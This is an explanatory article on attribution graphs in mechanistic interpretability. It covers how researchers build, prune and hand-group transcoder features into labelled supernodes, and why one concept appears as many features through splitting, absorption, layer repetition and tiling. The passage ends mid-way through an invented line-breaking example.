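# Grouping features into supernodes in attribution graphs, and the right level of detail for explaining a language model

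## What is an attribution graph, and why is it hard to read?

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model to one particular output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, pieces of the model's internal activity and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number showing how strongly one node increased or decreased another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version now commonly used at the AI company Anthropic, and other groups have since rebuilt it for open models. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks work internally.

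The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model continues with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. It might also have memorised the whole answer, and the output would be the same. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both a chain that runs through Texas and a shortcut beside it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, describe the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The graphs behind these findings are complicated, mostly because of how researchers build them.

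### The parts of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the Dallas prompt, each word is roughly one token. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which works on the result of the layer before. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two halves, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, which is how information about Dallas reaches the final word "is", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called an output logit, for every possible next token, and here "Austin" scores highest.

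### From neurons to features

Researchers moved away from using neurons as the nodes of causal graphs, even though neurons are the model's own components, because so many of them looked polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that neurons also pose a practical problem, because they often sit at some value other than zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is "on".

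To address this, researchers trained a second, wider network, called a dictionary, on the model's internal activity. The dictionary's units are called features. It learns to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping few features active at a time. A dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as the activity has dimensions, so each feature can be narrow. Many features match a concept that a person can name, such as Texas.

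A transcoder is a dictionary that imitates a computation. (Its older relative, the sparse autoencoder, only reconstructs the activity it has just read.) The transcoder takes in what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out:

a = f(W_enc · x)  
ŷ = W_dec · a

Here x is the residual stream, a is the list of feature activities, ŷ is the predicted MLP output, and f sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activity.

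In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Cross-layer features make explanations shorter. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output took 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But cross-layer features can also misrepresent how the model works. Where the model boosts the same concept at many layers in turn, the graph may show a single early feature producing the whole effect.

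Some researchers now dispute the case against neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence, and that flawed architecture and weak tools made one much-studied image model look more tangled than such networks need to be. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined a recent open language model and found that most neurons have either one role or one that dominates causally. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron fired both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the Gospel writer John,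 and both times it added "John". A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs but have a consistent effect on the output, so critics and defenders of neurons may both have described the same units correctly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, however, still start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic.

The dispute has only a limited effect on how easy a graph is to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give about as sparse a set of nodes as sparse autoencoder features do. But when they built a full pipeline on raw neurons, described in *ADAG* (2026), they still had to group the neurons before a person could make sense of the result.

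### A copy of the model for one prompt

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's features produces a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough substitute for the original. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, and small errors compound from layer to layer.

They deal with this by building a local replacement model, a copy fitted to a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, for example the Dallas prompt, and record the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They add each gap back into the copy as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also record the attention patterns (how much each position drew on every other) and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream before it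 enters a layer. They keep all of these fixed at their recorded values in the copy. The copy's activity and output then match the original's exactly, but only for this prompt.

Freezing these quantities makes the direct effects between features linear. For example, a "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" can affect a "say Austin" feature at the token "is" ("say X" is the usual label for a feature that promotes the output X). With the attention pattern fixed, moving information between the two positions is multiplication by a fixed matrix. Dividing by a recorded denominator is multiplication by a constant, and the residual stream only adds. The MLPs are nonlinear, but the features replace them, and any influence that passes through a third feature counts as a separate path with its own edges. So if the "Texas" feature's activity doubles, its direct input to "say Austin" also doubles. The only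 remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

But the copy is guaranteed to match the original model only while nothing is changed, and any change can make the two diverge. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the match got considerably worse in later layers. A graph is therefore a set of hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by steering, which means setting or scaling the activity of chosen features in the original model and observing the effect on its output.

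### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the frozen weight between the two. To get that weight, one takes the source's decoder vectors, carries them along every linear route through attention and the residual stream, and measures how well what arrives lines up with the target's encoder vector. Edges from tokens and error nodes work the same way, except that the node's own vector stands in for activity times decoder. The target's total input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of the edges coming in:

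h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

Suppose that the "say Austin" feature had only three inputs. The numbers here are invented; a real feature has many more edges.

| Source feature | Activity | Frozen weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| say a capital | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| state | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Total input** | | | **3.0** |

If the threshold is 1.5, the feature is on. Removing the "Texas" edge lowers the input to 1.0, which switches the feature off. Removing the "say a capital" edge instead leaves 1.8, so the feature stays on but is weaker. The sum is exact for this prompt, but because of the threshold, the size of an edge is not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

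Because the attention pattern is frozen, the edges also show what information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why the model attended to "Dallas". That may not matter much for this prompt, but for some prompts it is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question where the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model identified B as the correct answer.

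### Pruning, and what is left

Every token has its own active features, and each feature can have edges to many later ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most have little effect on the output, so researchers prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that contribute least.

Direct edges to the output are a poor guide to what to keep, because a feature like "Texas" may do most of its work through other features. The pruning algorithm in *Circuit Tracing* therefore counts indirect influence. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix M. Its square covers paths of two steps, its cube paths of three, and the sum

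B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

covers paths of every length (I is the identity matrix). From B the algorithm computes each node's total influence on the output logits, weighted by how probable the model thinks each output is. It ranks the nodes, keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of all influence, and then trims the edges among them in the same manner, keeping about 98%. Taking absolute values means that a feature arguing against "Austin" ranks as high as an equally strong one in favour.

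With these defaults, a graph typically shrinks to about a tenth of its nodes and a five-hundredth of its edges, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. That is a good trade-off, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. They picked them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size. They also report results for other settings on one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score in the table is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones.

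| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

No row is an obvious place to stop. This graph is also small compared with many others, which still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) reduced the graph for the Dallas prompt to 42 features in Gemma-2-2B, but only by keeping just 40% of the influence. At 70%, their graphs for a varied set of other prompts had about 585 features. The acronym graph, which came from a different model and used a cross-layer transcoder, had 27 nodes at 70%, so the threshold alone gives little idea of how many nodes there will be to read.

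Someone then has to work out what the nodes mean, usually by looking through texts that activate each feature and the output tokens it promotes. Features near the input and the output tend to be easy to interpret. Those in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer, and error nodes have no interpretation. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

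Some of the graph's size comes from repetition, because one concept often appears as several features. In a graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt (with "Fact:" in front of it), six nodes at the token "Dallas", spread over layers 4 to 20, are grouped under the label "Texas". A group like this is called a supernode. It is a set of features with related roles on the prompt, which the researcher labels and treats as one node.

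## How do researchers group features by hand?

Grouping by hand turns a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes into a diagram with a handful of labelled boxes. Patel and colleagues used 15 public graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated by hand. On average, annotators placed about 34 features per graph in six or seven supernodes and left out the rest. Nobody has written a formal protocol, but the published accounts describe much the same routine. The researcher works back from the output, finds out what each important feature does, groups those that do the same job on the given prompt, names each group and drops the remaining features.

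### The tools

Researchers at Anthropic first grouped features by hand in their own interactive viewer. Anthropic (2025) then released an open-source library for making attribution graphs, with a public viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of open models. Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the library, describe a screen with the whole graph in one pane and a control for pruning it more or less strictly. When the user clicks on a node, the screen lists the nodes with the strongest edges into and out of it. If the node is a feature, the screen also shows the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses.

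According to Ameisen and colleagues, a researcher can pin a node to a separate pane by clicking it while holding Ctrl or Cmd, and merge pinned nodes into a supernode by clicking them while holding "g". The researcher can then name the supernode. The page's web address stores the pinned nodes, groups and names, so anyone with the link can check which features went into a supernode labelled "Texas".

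*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs with the tool about two weeks after its release. Two months later, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users could also steer a whole supernode from the same screen. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs with features for attention as well as MLPs, which gives annotators more kinds of node to label.

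### Working back from the output

Researchers often start at the output node, for example "Austin", and look at the nodes with the strongest edges into it. They pick one, look at what feeds it, and continue until the path reaches words of the prompt. Patel and colleagues note that human tracers habitually search backward like this, while their own software does not. Searching backward saves a lot of effort because many features are active on a prompt for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

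The researcher has to work out what each feature does. For features in the early layers, the texts that activate them are usually enough, but in the late layers the list of tokens they promote matters more. Ameisen and colleagues give two examples from the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes to make "NDAG". One feature is active on "digital" and close relatives such as "digitize", so they label it "digital". Another is active on several different tokens, but in every example the next piece of text is "dag", which is also the token the feature promotes most. They label it "say 'dag'".

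Other features are harder to label. One feature on a different prompt promotes the names of sports, but to see this the researcher has to recognise "lac" as the start of "lacrosse". In the texts that activate it, the next word often isn't a sport, though a sport could have appeared there. In the middle layers, the tokens a feature promotes are a weaker guide because much of its effect passes through other features, so the researcher may have to look at its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tentatively labelled one such feature "suppressing acronyms" because they could find no other pattern in its examples.

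Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check these labels, because they can plot a feature's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on the example texts alone. For instance, one feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labeled it as a feature for sums ending in 5 because of what came next in the texts. They expect their labels to be worse for features such as "Texas" or "refusal", which have no comparable plot.

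More examples can help researchers interpret a feature if they are relevant to the input being studied. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced a model that reads images as well as text. In a graph for a picture of a sea otter, they were unsure about some features after looking at the general collection of images. Checking those features against about 30 more pictures of sea otters made them much easier to interpret.

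### Deciding what belongs together

In the "NDAG" graph, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to different capitalisations and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one supernode.

Researchers call the relevant aspect of a feature's meaning a facet. Which features share a facet depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to make, so there is no single test for similarity. Researchers may group features that are active on similar texts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push each later node in the same direction. They have also tried to automate grouping by clustering features on their decoder vectors or on the graph's edges,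 but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

Because only one facet has to match, a group can contain features that look out of place. In the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues put a feature for law and government in Texas into the "Texas" group. The legal facet isn't especially relevant to finding the state's capital, though it might matter most for a question about Texan courts. Ameisen and colleagues group features even more loosely for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their group for Jordan includes features for the name Michael, features for other celebrities, and one feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

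This is reasonable because the word "synergy" isn't in the prompt, so what the feature does in texts about synergy is irrelevant to this answer. But the group's name then describes the role the researcher thinks the feature plays here, which the feature's example texts only partly support. If the researcher has picked the wrong facet, the diagram won't show the mistake.

The same principle determines how fine the groups should be. Patel and colleagues, who wrote instructions for a language model to group features, say that on the Dallas prompt, features for the states around Texas might share one supernode while Texas keeps its own. A question about Louisiana would presumably call for different groups.

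### The Dallas graph

The human-annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues published for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how these decisions turn out in practice. The annotators pinned 26 nodes. One is the output, and three are the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The other 22 are feature nodes, but they come from 21 distinct features, because one feature appears at two positions. Nineteen of the feature nodes went into five supernodes:

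| Supernode | Position | Layers | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 | 5 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 | 2 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 | 6 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 | 2 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 | 4 |

The remaining three feature nodes, all at "is", stand alone.

The annotators kept "capital" and "say a capital city" apart because the "capital" features are active where the model reads the word, while the "say a capital city" features are active at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce an answer. Putting both in one box would hide the difference between reading the question and preparing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues make the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "capital" promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". Patel and colleagues built the split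 into their software as a fixed rule, so it can merge a "say X" feature only with other "say X" features.

The line isn't always clear, though, and the label "capital cities / say a capital city" straddles it. One member of that group is feature 5943 in layer 21. According to Lin, an older automatic labelling method described this feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also looks at promoted tokens, gave the single word "cities", without a "say". So this one feature has had three descriptions, and the choice between them affects which box it belongs in. (Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels too, but generally found human ones more reliable.)

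The "Texas" group merges features that span most of the depth of a 26-layer model into one box. This makes the diagram much shorter, but it hides any edge from an early Texas feature to a later one. A reader can no longer see which layer Texas first appears in, or whether the later features merely repeat the earlier ones.

The annotators were less consistent about whether to merge instances of a feature at different token positions. One feature in layer 20 is active at both "Dallas" and "is". They put the first instance in the "Texas" group and left the second on its own. But in their graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model continues with "baloncesto" (basketball), the "basketball" group contains instances of one feature at both "Jordan" and "al". Both choices are defensible. Lindsey and colleagues often find a feature active on many nearby tokens, with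 similar edges at each, which is a reason to merge. But attention had to carry the information from one position to the other, and a merged box hides this step.

The label "preposition followed by place name" is odd in another way, because the features under it are active on "is", which is a verb. The label probably describes the texts on which these features are most active. On this prompt, they are presumably useful only for indicating that a place name comes next.

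Lin's hypothesis describes the same behaviour more briefly, as Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. This version leaves out the preposition group and doesn't show "capital" and "say a capital city" as separate steps. It may be enough to explain the answer to a newcomer, but it would be too coarse for someone who wanted to know how the model combines the state with the request for its capital.

### Edges between supernodes

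Once the boxes are in place, the diagram needs arrows between them. The simplest rule, which Yang and colleagues use, is to add up all the edges that run from a member of one group to a member of the other:

E(S→T) = sum of A(s→t) over every s in S and every t in T

Here S and T are the two groups, and A(s→t) is the edge between two individual nodes. A sum like this tends to grow with the number of members, so a large group can have a thick arrow even if each feature has a modest effect. In the "NDAG" graph, the "say D_" group has six features and the "say _A" group has one.

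Adding up signed numbers can also hide a conflict. Suppose that a group has two features, one with an edge of +5 to "say Austin" and one with an edge of −4. Another group has a single feature with an edge of +1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Source group | Individual edges | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | +5, −4 | +1 | 9 |
| One feature | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Both groups get the same thin arrow. But switching off the +5 feature alone would lower the input to "say Austin" by 5, and switching off the −4 feature alone would raise it by 4. Switching off both would lower it by only 1, so someone who tests the group as a whole could conclude that it hardly matters. Reporting the sum of absolute values next to the plain sum would reveal the cancellation, as would splitting the group.

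A researcher who groups features only by the texts that activate them can easily put features with opposite effects in the same supernode. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late-layer feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but makes that word less likely. They suspect, but are not certain, that such features help regulate the model's confidence. The feature seems to belong in the "say Austin" supernode if the researcher reads only the texts, but the list of tokens it promotes and suppresses shows that it has the opposite effect. The rule that members should push each later node in the same direction would exclude it, but only if the researcher checks the signs.

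Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average in place of the plain sum:

E(S→T) = Σₜ [ f(t) · Σₛ A′(s→t) ] / Σₜ f(t)

The inner sum collects everything that one target feature t receives from the source group, with A′ for the individual edges. The weight f(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose that "say Austin" has two members. The first gets 90% of its input from outside and receives 0.5 from "Texas". The second gets only 20% from outside, because it mostly follows the first, and receives 0.1. The arrow from "Texas" then has weight

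(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43

whereas an unweighted average would give 0.3. This makes sense if the aim is to show how a signal enters a group, since features that mainly echo other members count for less. It also stops the arrow from growing just because the target group is large. It doesn't prevent cancellation, because the +5 and the −4 still meet inside the inner sum.

### Measuring what the graph leaves out

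Two scores measure how much of the model's computation a graph accounts for. Both use the pruning algorithm's rescaled edges, where the inputs to each node sum to one. All influence on the output then starts at either a word of the prompt or an error node.

The replacement score is the share that starts at the words:

R = total influence of the token nodes on the output

A path counts towards this only if it runs all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node along the way. The completeness score is more lenient. It looks at each node separately and asks how much of its direct input comes from something other than an error:

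C = Σₙ I(n) · (1 − e(n)) / Σₙ I(n)

Here I(n) is the influence of node n on the output, e(n) is the share of n's input that comes from error nodes, and the sum runs over all nodes that receive input. When researchers score a pruned graph, they also treat the removed nodes as error nodes.

A short invented chain shows the difference. The output gets all its input from feature B. Feature B gets 80% from feature A and 20% from an error node. Feature A gets half from the word "Dallas" and half from an error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. For completeness, the output and B each have a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.8, which gives

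C = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.79

Most of each node's direct input is explained, but less than half of the whole effect traces back to the prompt. The gap tends to widen as paths get longer, because an error node can contribute at every step. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the same short prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. A likely reason is that the per-layer graph has longer paths.

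These scores are useful for deciding which nodes to keep, but not how to group them, because both depend only on the individual nodes and edges. If someone put the "Texas" and "capital" features of the Dallas graph into one group, neither score would change. Ameisen and colleagues say the coherence of their groups deserves evaluation, but they don't measure it and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

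Lindsey and colleagues also choose not to score their final diagrams, because they leave out nodes on purpose. On an addition problem, many features represent only that the text is about mathematics, and others promote numbers in general. The model needs these features, but they don't explain why it gives one number and not another. The researchers call such parts "boring" circuits and mostly omit them. A low score would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the researcher missed something important or only that the diagram omits these general features.

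The omissions are large. The 34 or so features that the human annotators grouped are only about 6% of those in the graphs that Patel and colleagues made for the same prompts at a 70% threshold. (That figure may exaggerate what the annotators discarded. The link to the Dallas graph opens at a stricter threshold of 60%, so they may have started from fewer nodes.)

### Time and judgement

The estimate of one to two hours per graph comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who write that the overall picture is usually clear by then, and that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. Experiments to check the result can take longer. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a Neuronpedia podcast's figure of about two hours for an experienced tracer. None of these numbers comes from a timed study, and they all describe people with practice, so a beginner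 would probably be slower. At the expert rate, a hundred prompts would take 100 to 200 hours, so analyzing graphs by hand is perhaps practical for a handful of case studies but too slow for a survey of how a model behaves.

Yang and colleagues still prefer human annotation, which they say gives the most accurate and interpretable account of a model's mechanism. They assume this without testing it, and acknowledge that the human effort involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

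Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic write that manual grouping "is labor-intensive and likely loses information" and is "inherently somewhat subjective". They suspect that outside arithmetic they are lumping together features with different roles at different depths, under broad labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity". They also point out that the graphs for two prompts may each have a "Texas" supernode with different features inside, so the shared label alone doesn't establish that the model used the same mechanism for both.

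The subjectivity is also a problem between researchers. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* says that different people produce inconsistent sets of categories. Its companion post on LessWrong, written after a manual analysis of the Dallas graph, says that researchers usually group features by intuition and then refine the groups by trial and error.

Researchers can safely refine their groups by rereading example texts and moving a feature to a group that fits it better. But if they try several groupings and keep the one that responds best to steering, the steering result is no longer an independent test of the group. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by finalizing their labels and supernodes before they measure the effect of any intervention.

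## Why does one concept appear as many features?

The Dallas graph has six "Texas" nodes at a single word, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell why. The dictionary may have divided one broad feature into narrower ones, or the model may have written the same concept at several layers. A specific feature may also activate in place of a more general one on some inputs. Some concepts are quantities, such as the length of a line of text, and a dictionary covers those with a series of features that each respond to part of the range. A researcher who merges features needs some idea of which explanation applies, because merging is nearly harmless in some cases but removes the details the researcher needs in others.

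### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Researchers choose a dictionary's size before they train it, and the size affects which features they get. A feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower features in a large one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an early example from Anthropic's 2023 work. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a format that writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had one feature for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

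Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They wanted to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is split from features in a smaller one. To test this, they moved features from one dictionary into another, which they call stitching. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary reduces the smaller one's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they mostly sort features by how closely their decoder vectors match. For GPT-2, they treat a feature as new if its best match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity below 0.7.

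When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 features represent much the same concepts as the original 768. So at this size, enlarging the dictionary seems to have added mostly new concepts, with a modest amount of splitting. The balance could be quite different in a dictionary with millions of features.

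Merging split features roughly recovers the broad feature that a smaller dictionary would have had. It also removes the distinction between them, and whether that matters depends on the prompt. It didn't matter for the three "Digital" features in the "NDAG" graph. But if a model had to continue a base64 string, the difference between letters and digits might be what a researcher wants to explain.

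Because of splitting, the number of features in a supernode is also a poor sign of how important the concept is. Someone with a larger dictionary might find nine "Texas" features where someone else found six, in the same model and on the same prompt. The usual scores for dictionaries don't detect splitting. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a sparse autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several.

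### Features that are combinations

Leask and colleagues found that some features in a larger dictionary closely match several features in a smaller one. Splitting alone doesn't explain this, because it would produce a tree in which each narrow feature has only one broad parent.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and a blue square would activate only one. Training penalises a dictionary for having many features active at once, so the nine combinations can score better even though they add no information.

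To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. They call it a meta-SAE. It approximates each decoder vector as a sum of a few shared parts:

d(i) ≈ m(i,1) · u(1) + m(i,2) · u(2) + …

Here d(i) is the decoder vector of feature i, the u's are the parts, and most of the weights m are zero. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 parts from a dictionary of 49,152 features and used about four per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

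These breakdowns capture real structure, but they are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. In another test, a language model read descriptions of the parts and had to pick which of five features they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the four wrong candidates were random features, which made the test fairly easy. More convincingly, the parts look much like the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers swapped each part for its closest ordinary feature and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

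Leask and colleagues use this to argue against the idea that a big enough dictionary will find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their small dictionaries were incomplete, and their large ones contained features that could be broken down. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They also used sparse autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs mostly use transcoders, but transcoders have a similar sparsity penalty and so probably learn combinations too. Some other method might still find canonical units, if they exist.

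A supernode diagram puts each node in only one box, which is awkward when a feature has several parts. Leask and colleagues broke down a feature for rugby into parts for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. That feature could belong with "sport" on one prompt and with "Ireland" on another. This helps explain why annotators have to choose which facet of the features to use before they can group anything.

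There is an alternative in principle. The weight of an edge is linear in the source's decoder vector, so one could divide the edge exactly among the feature's parts:

A(s→t) = A₁ + A₂ + … + remainder

The "sport" part of the rugby feature would then go to one group and the "Ireland" part to another. But the remainder could be large when the parts explain only slightly more than half of the variance.

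### Absorption

A dictionary can also have a general feature that is inactive where a reader would expect it to be active, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for Texas and another for Dallas. Every text about Dallas is also about Texas, so both should be active. But if the decoder vector for "Dallas" also includes the Texas direction, the dictionary can represent the same information with one active feature instead of two, which the sparsity penalty favours. The "Texas" feature would then respond to Houston and to Texan weather but not to Dallas. Its example texts would all be about Texas, so a researcher reading them would have no reason to doubt the label.

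Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, suspect that this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found early features that respond to tokens of a certain length, such as long words, but some common tokens activate none of them. They think features for those tokens may have partly absorbed the length information. They didn't measure the absorption, so the example is plausible but not demonstrated.

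Grouping can only partly fix this problem, because it merges features and the "Dallas" feature needs to be divided. In the invented example, a "Texas" supernode that held only the general feature would be absent from the Dallas graph, and a researcher might conclude that the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Adding the "Dallas" feature to the supernode brings Texas back, but the supernode then contains both the city and the state, which are the two steps that the graph was supposed to separate.

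### Repetition across layers and positions

Per-layer transcoders give each layer its own dictionary, which has to reproduce what that layer's MLP adds. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, each dictionary needs a feature for it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the model should answer "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in layer 1.

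True duplicates are the easiest case for merging. If two features have the same decoder vector d and activities a₁ and a₂, then together they add

a₁ · d + a₂ · d = (a₁ + a₂) · d

and any node that reads from both receives only the total. One feature with activity a₁ + a₂ would have had the same effect, so merging them loses nothing about what happens later. Copies at different layers are rarely this exact, but there is some evidence that position in the stack doesn't change much. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that also holds for features, an early "Copenhagen" and a late one are saying much the same thing to the layers above them.

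Merging features into one node hides the order in which they act. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. If a researcher puts all the Copenhagen nodes in one box and all the Denmark nodes in another, arrows run in both directions between the boxes, forming a loop. The original graph has no loops because influence only runs forward through the layers. A cross-layer transcoder also hides this mutual reinforcement, which is one way it can misrepresent the model.

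Repetition across positions is simpler. The same feature is active at several words, so its encoder and decoder are the same each time, and only its activity and its route through attention differ. This repetition adds little to the size of the Dallas graph, where only one of the pinned features appears twice, but it could well matter more in longer prompts.

### Quantities covered by many features

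Merging features does the most harm when each one covers part of a range of numbers. In the best-studied case, Gurnee and colleagues looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model continuing one has to predict the line breaks. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line. It also has to estimate the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

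The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. The activity of ten features varied smoothly with this count. For example, one responds at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Researchers call this pattern tiling.

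The model's average internal state for each count from 1 to 150 traces a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The ten features act like markers along the curve. Combining two or three neighbouring features reproduces the points between them quite well, with slight kinks near the markers.

An invented example shows why such features can't be merged like duplicates. Suppose one feature peaks at 40 characters and the next at 50, the line width is 50, and the next word needs 5 characters. For simplicity, assume the count is the average of the two peaks, weighted by each feature's activity.

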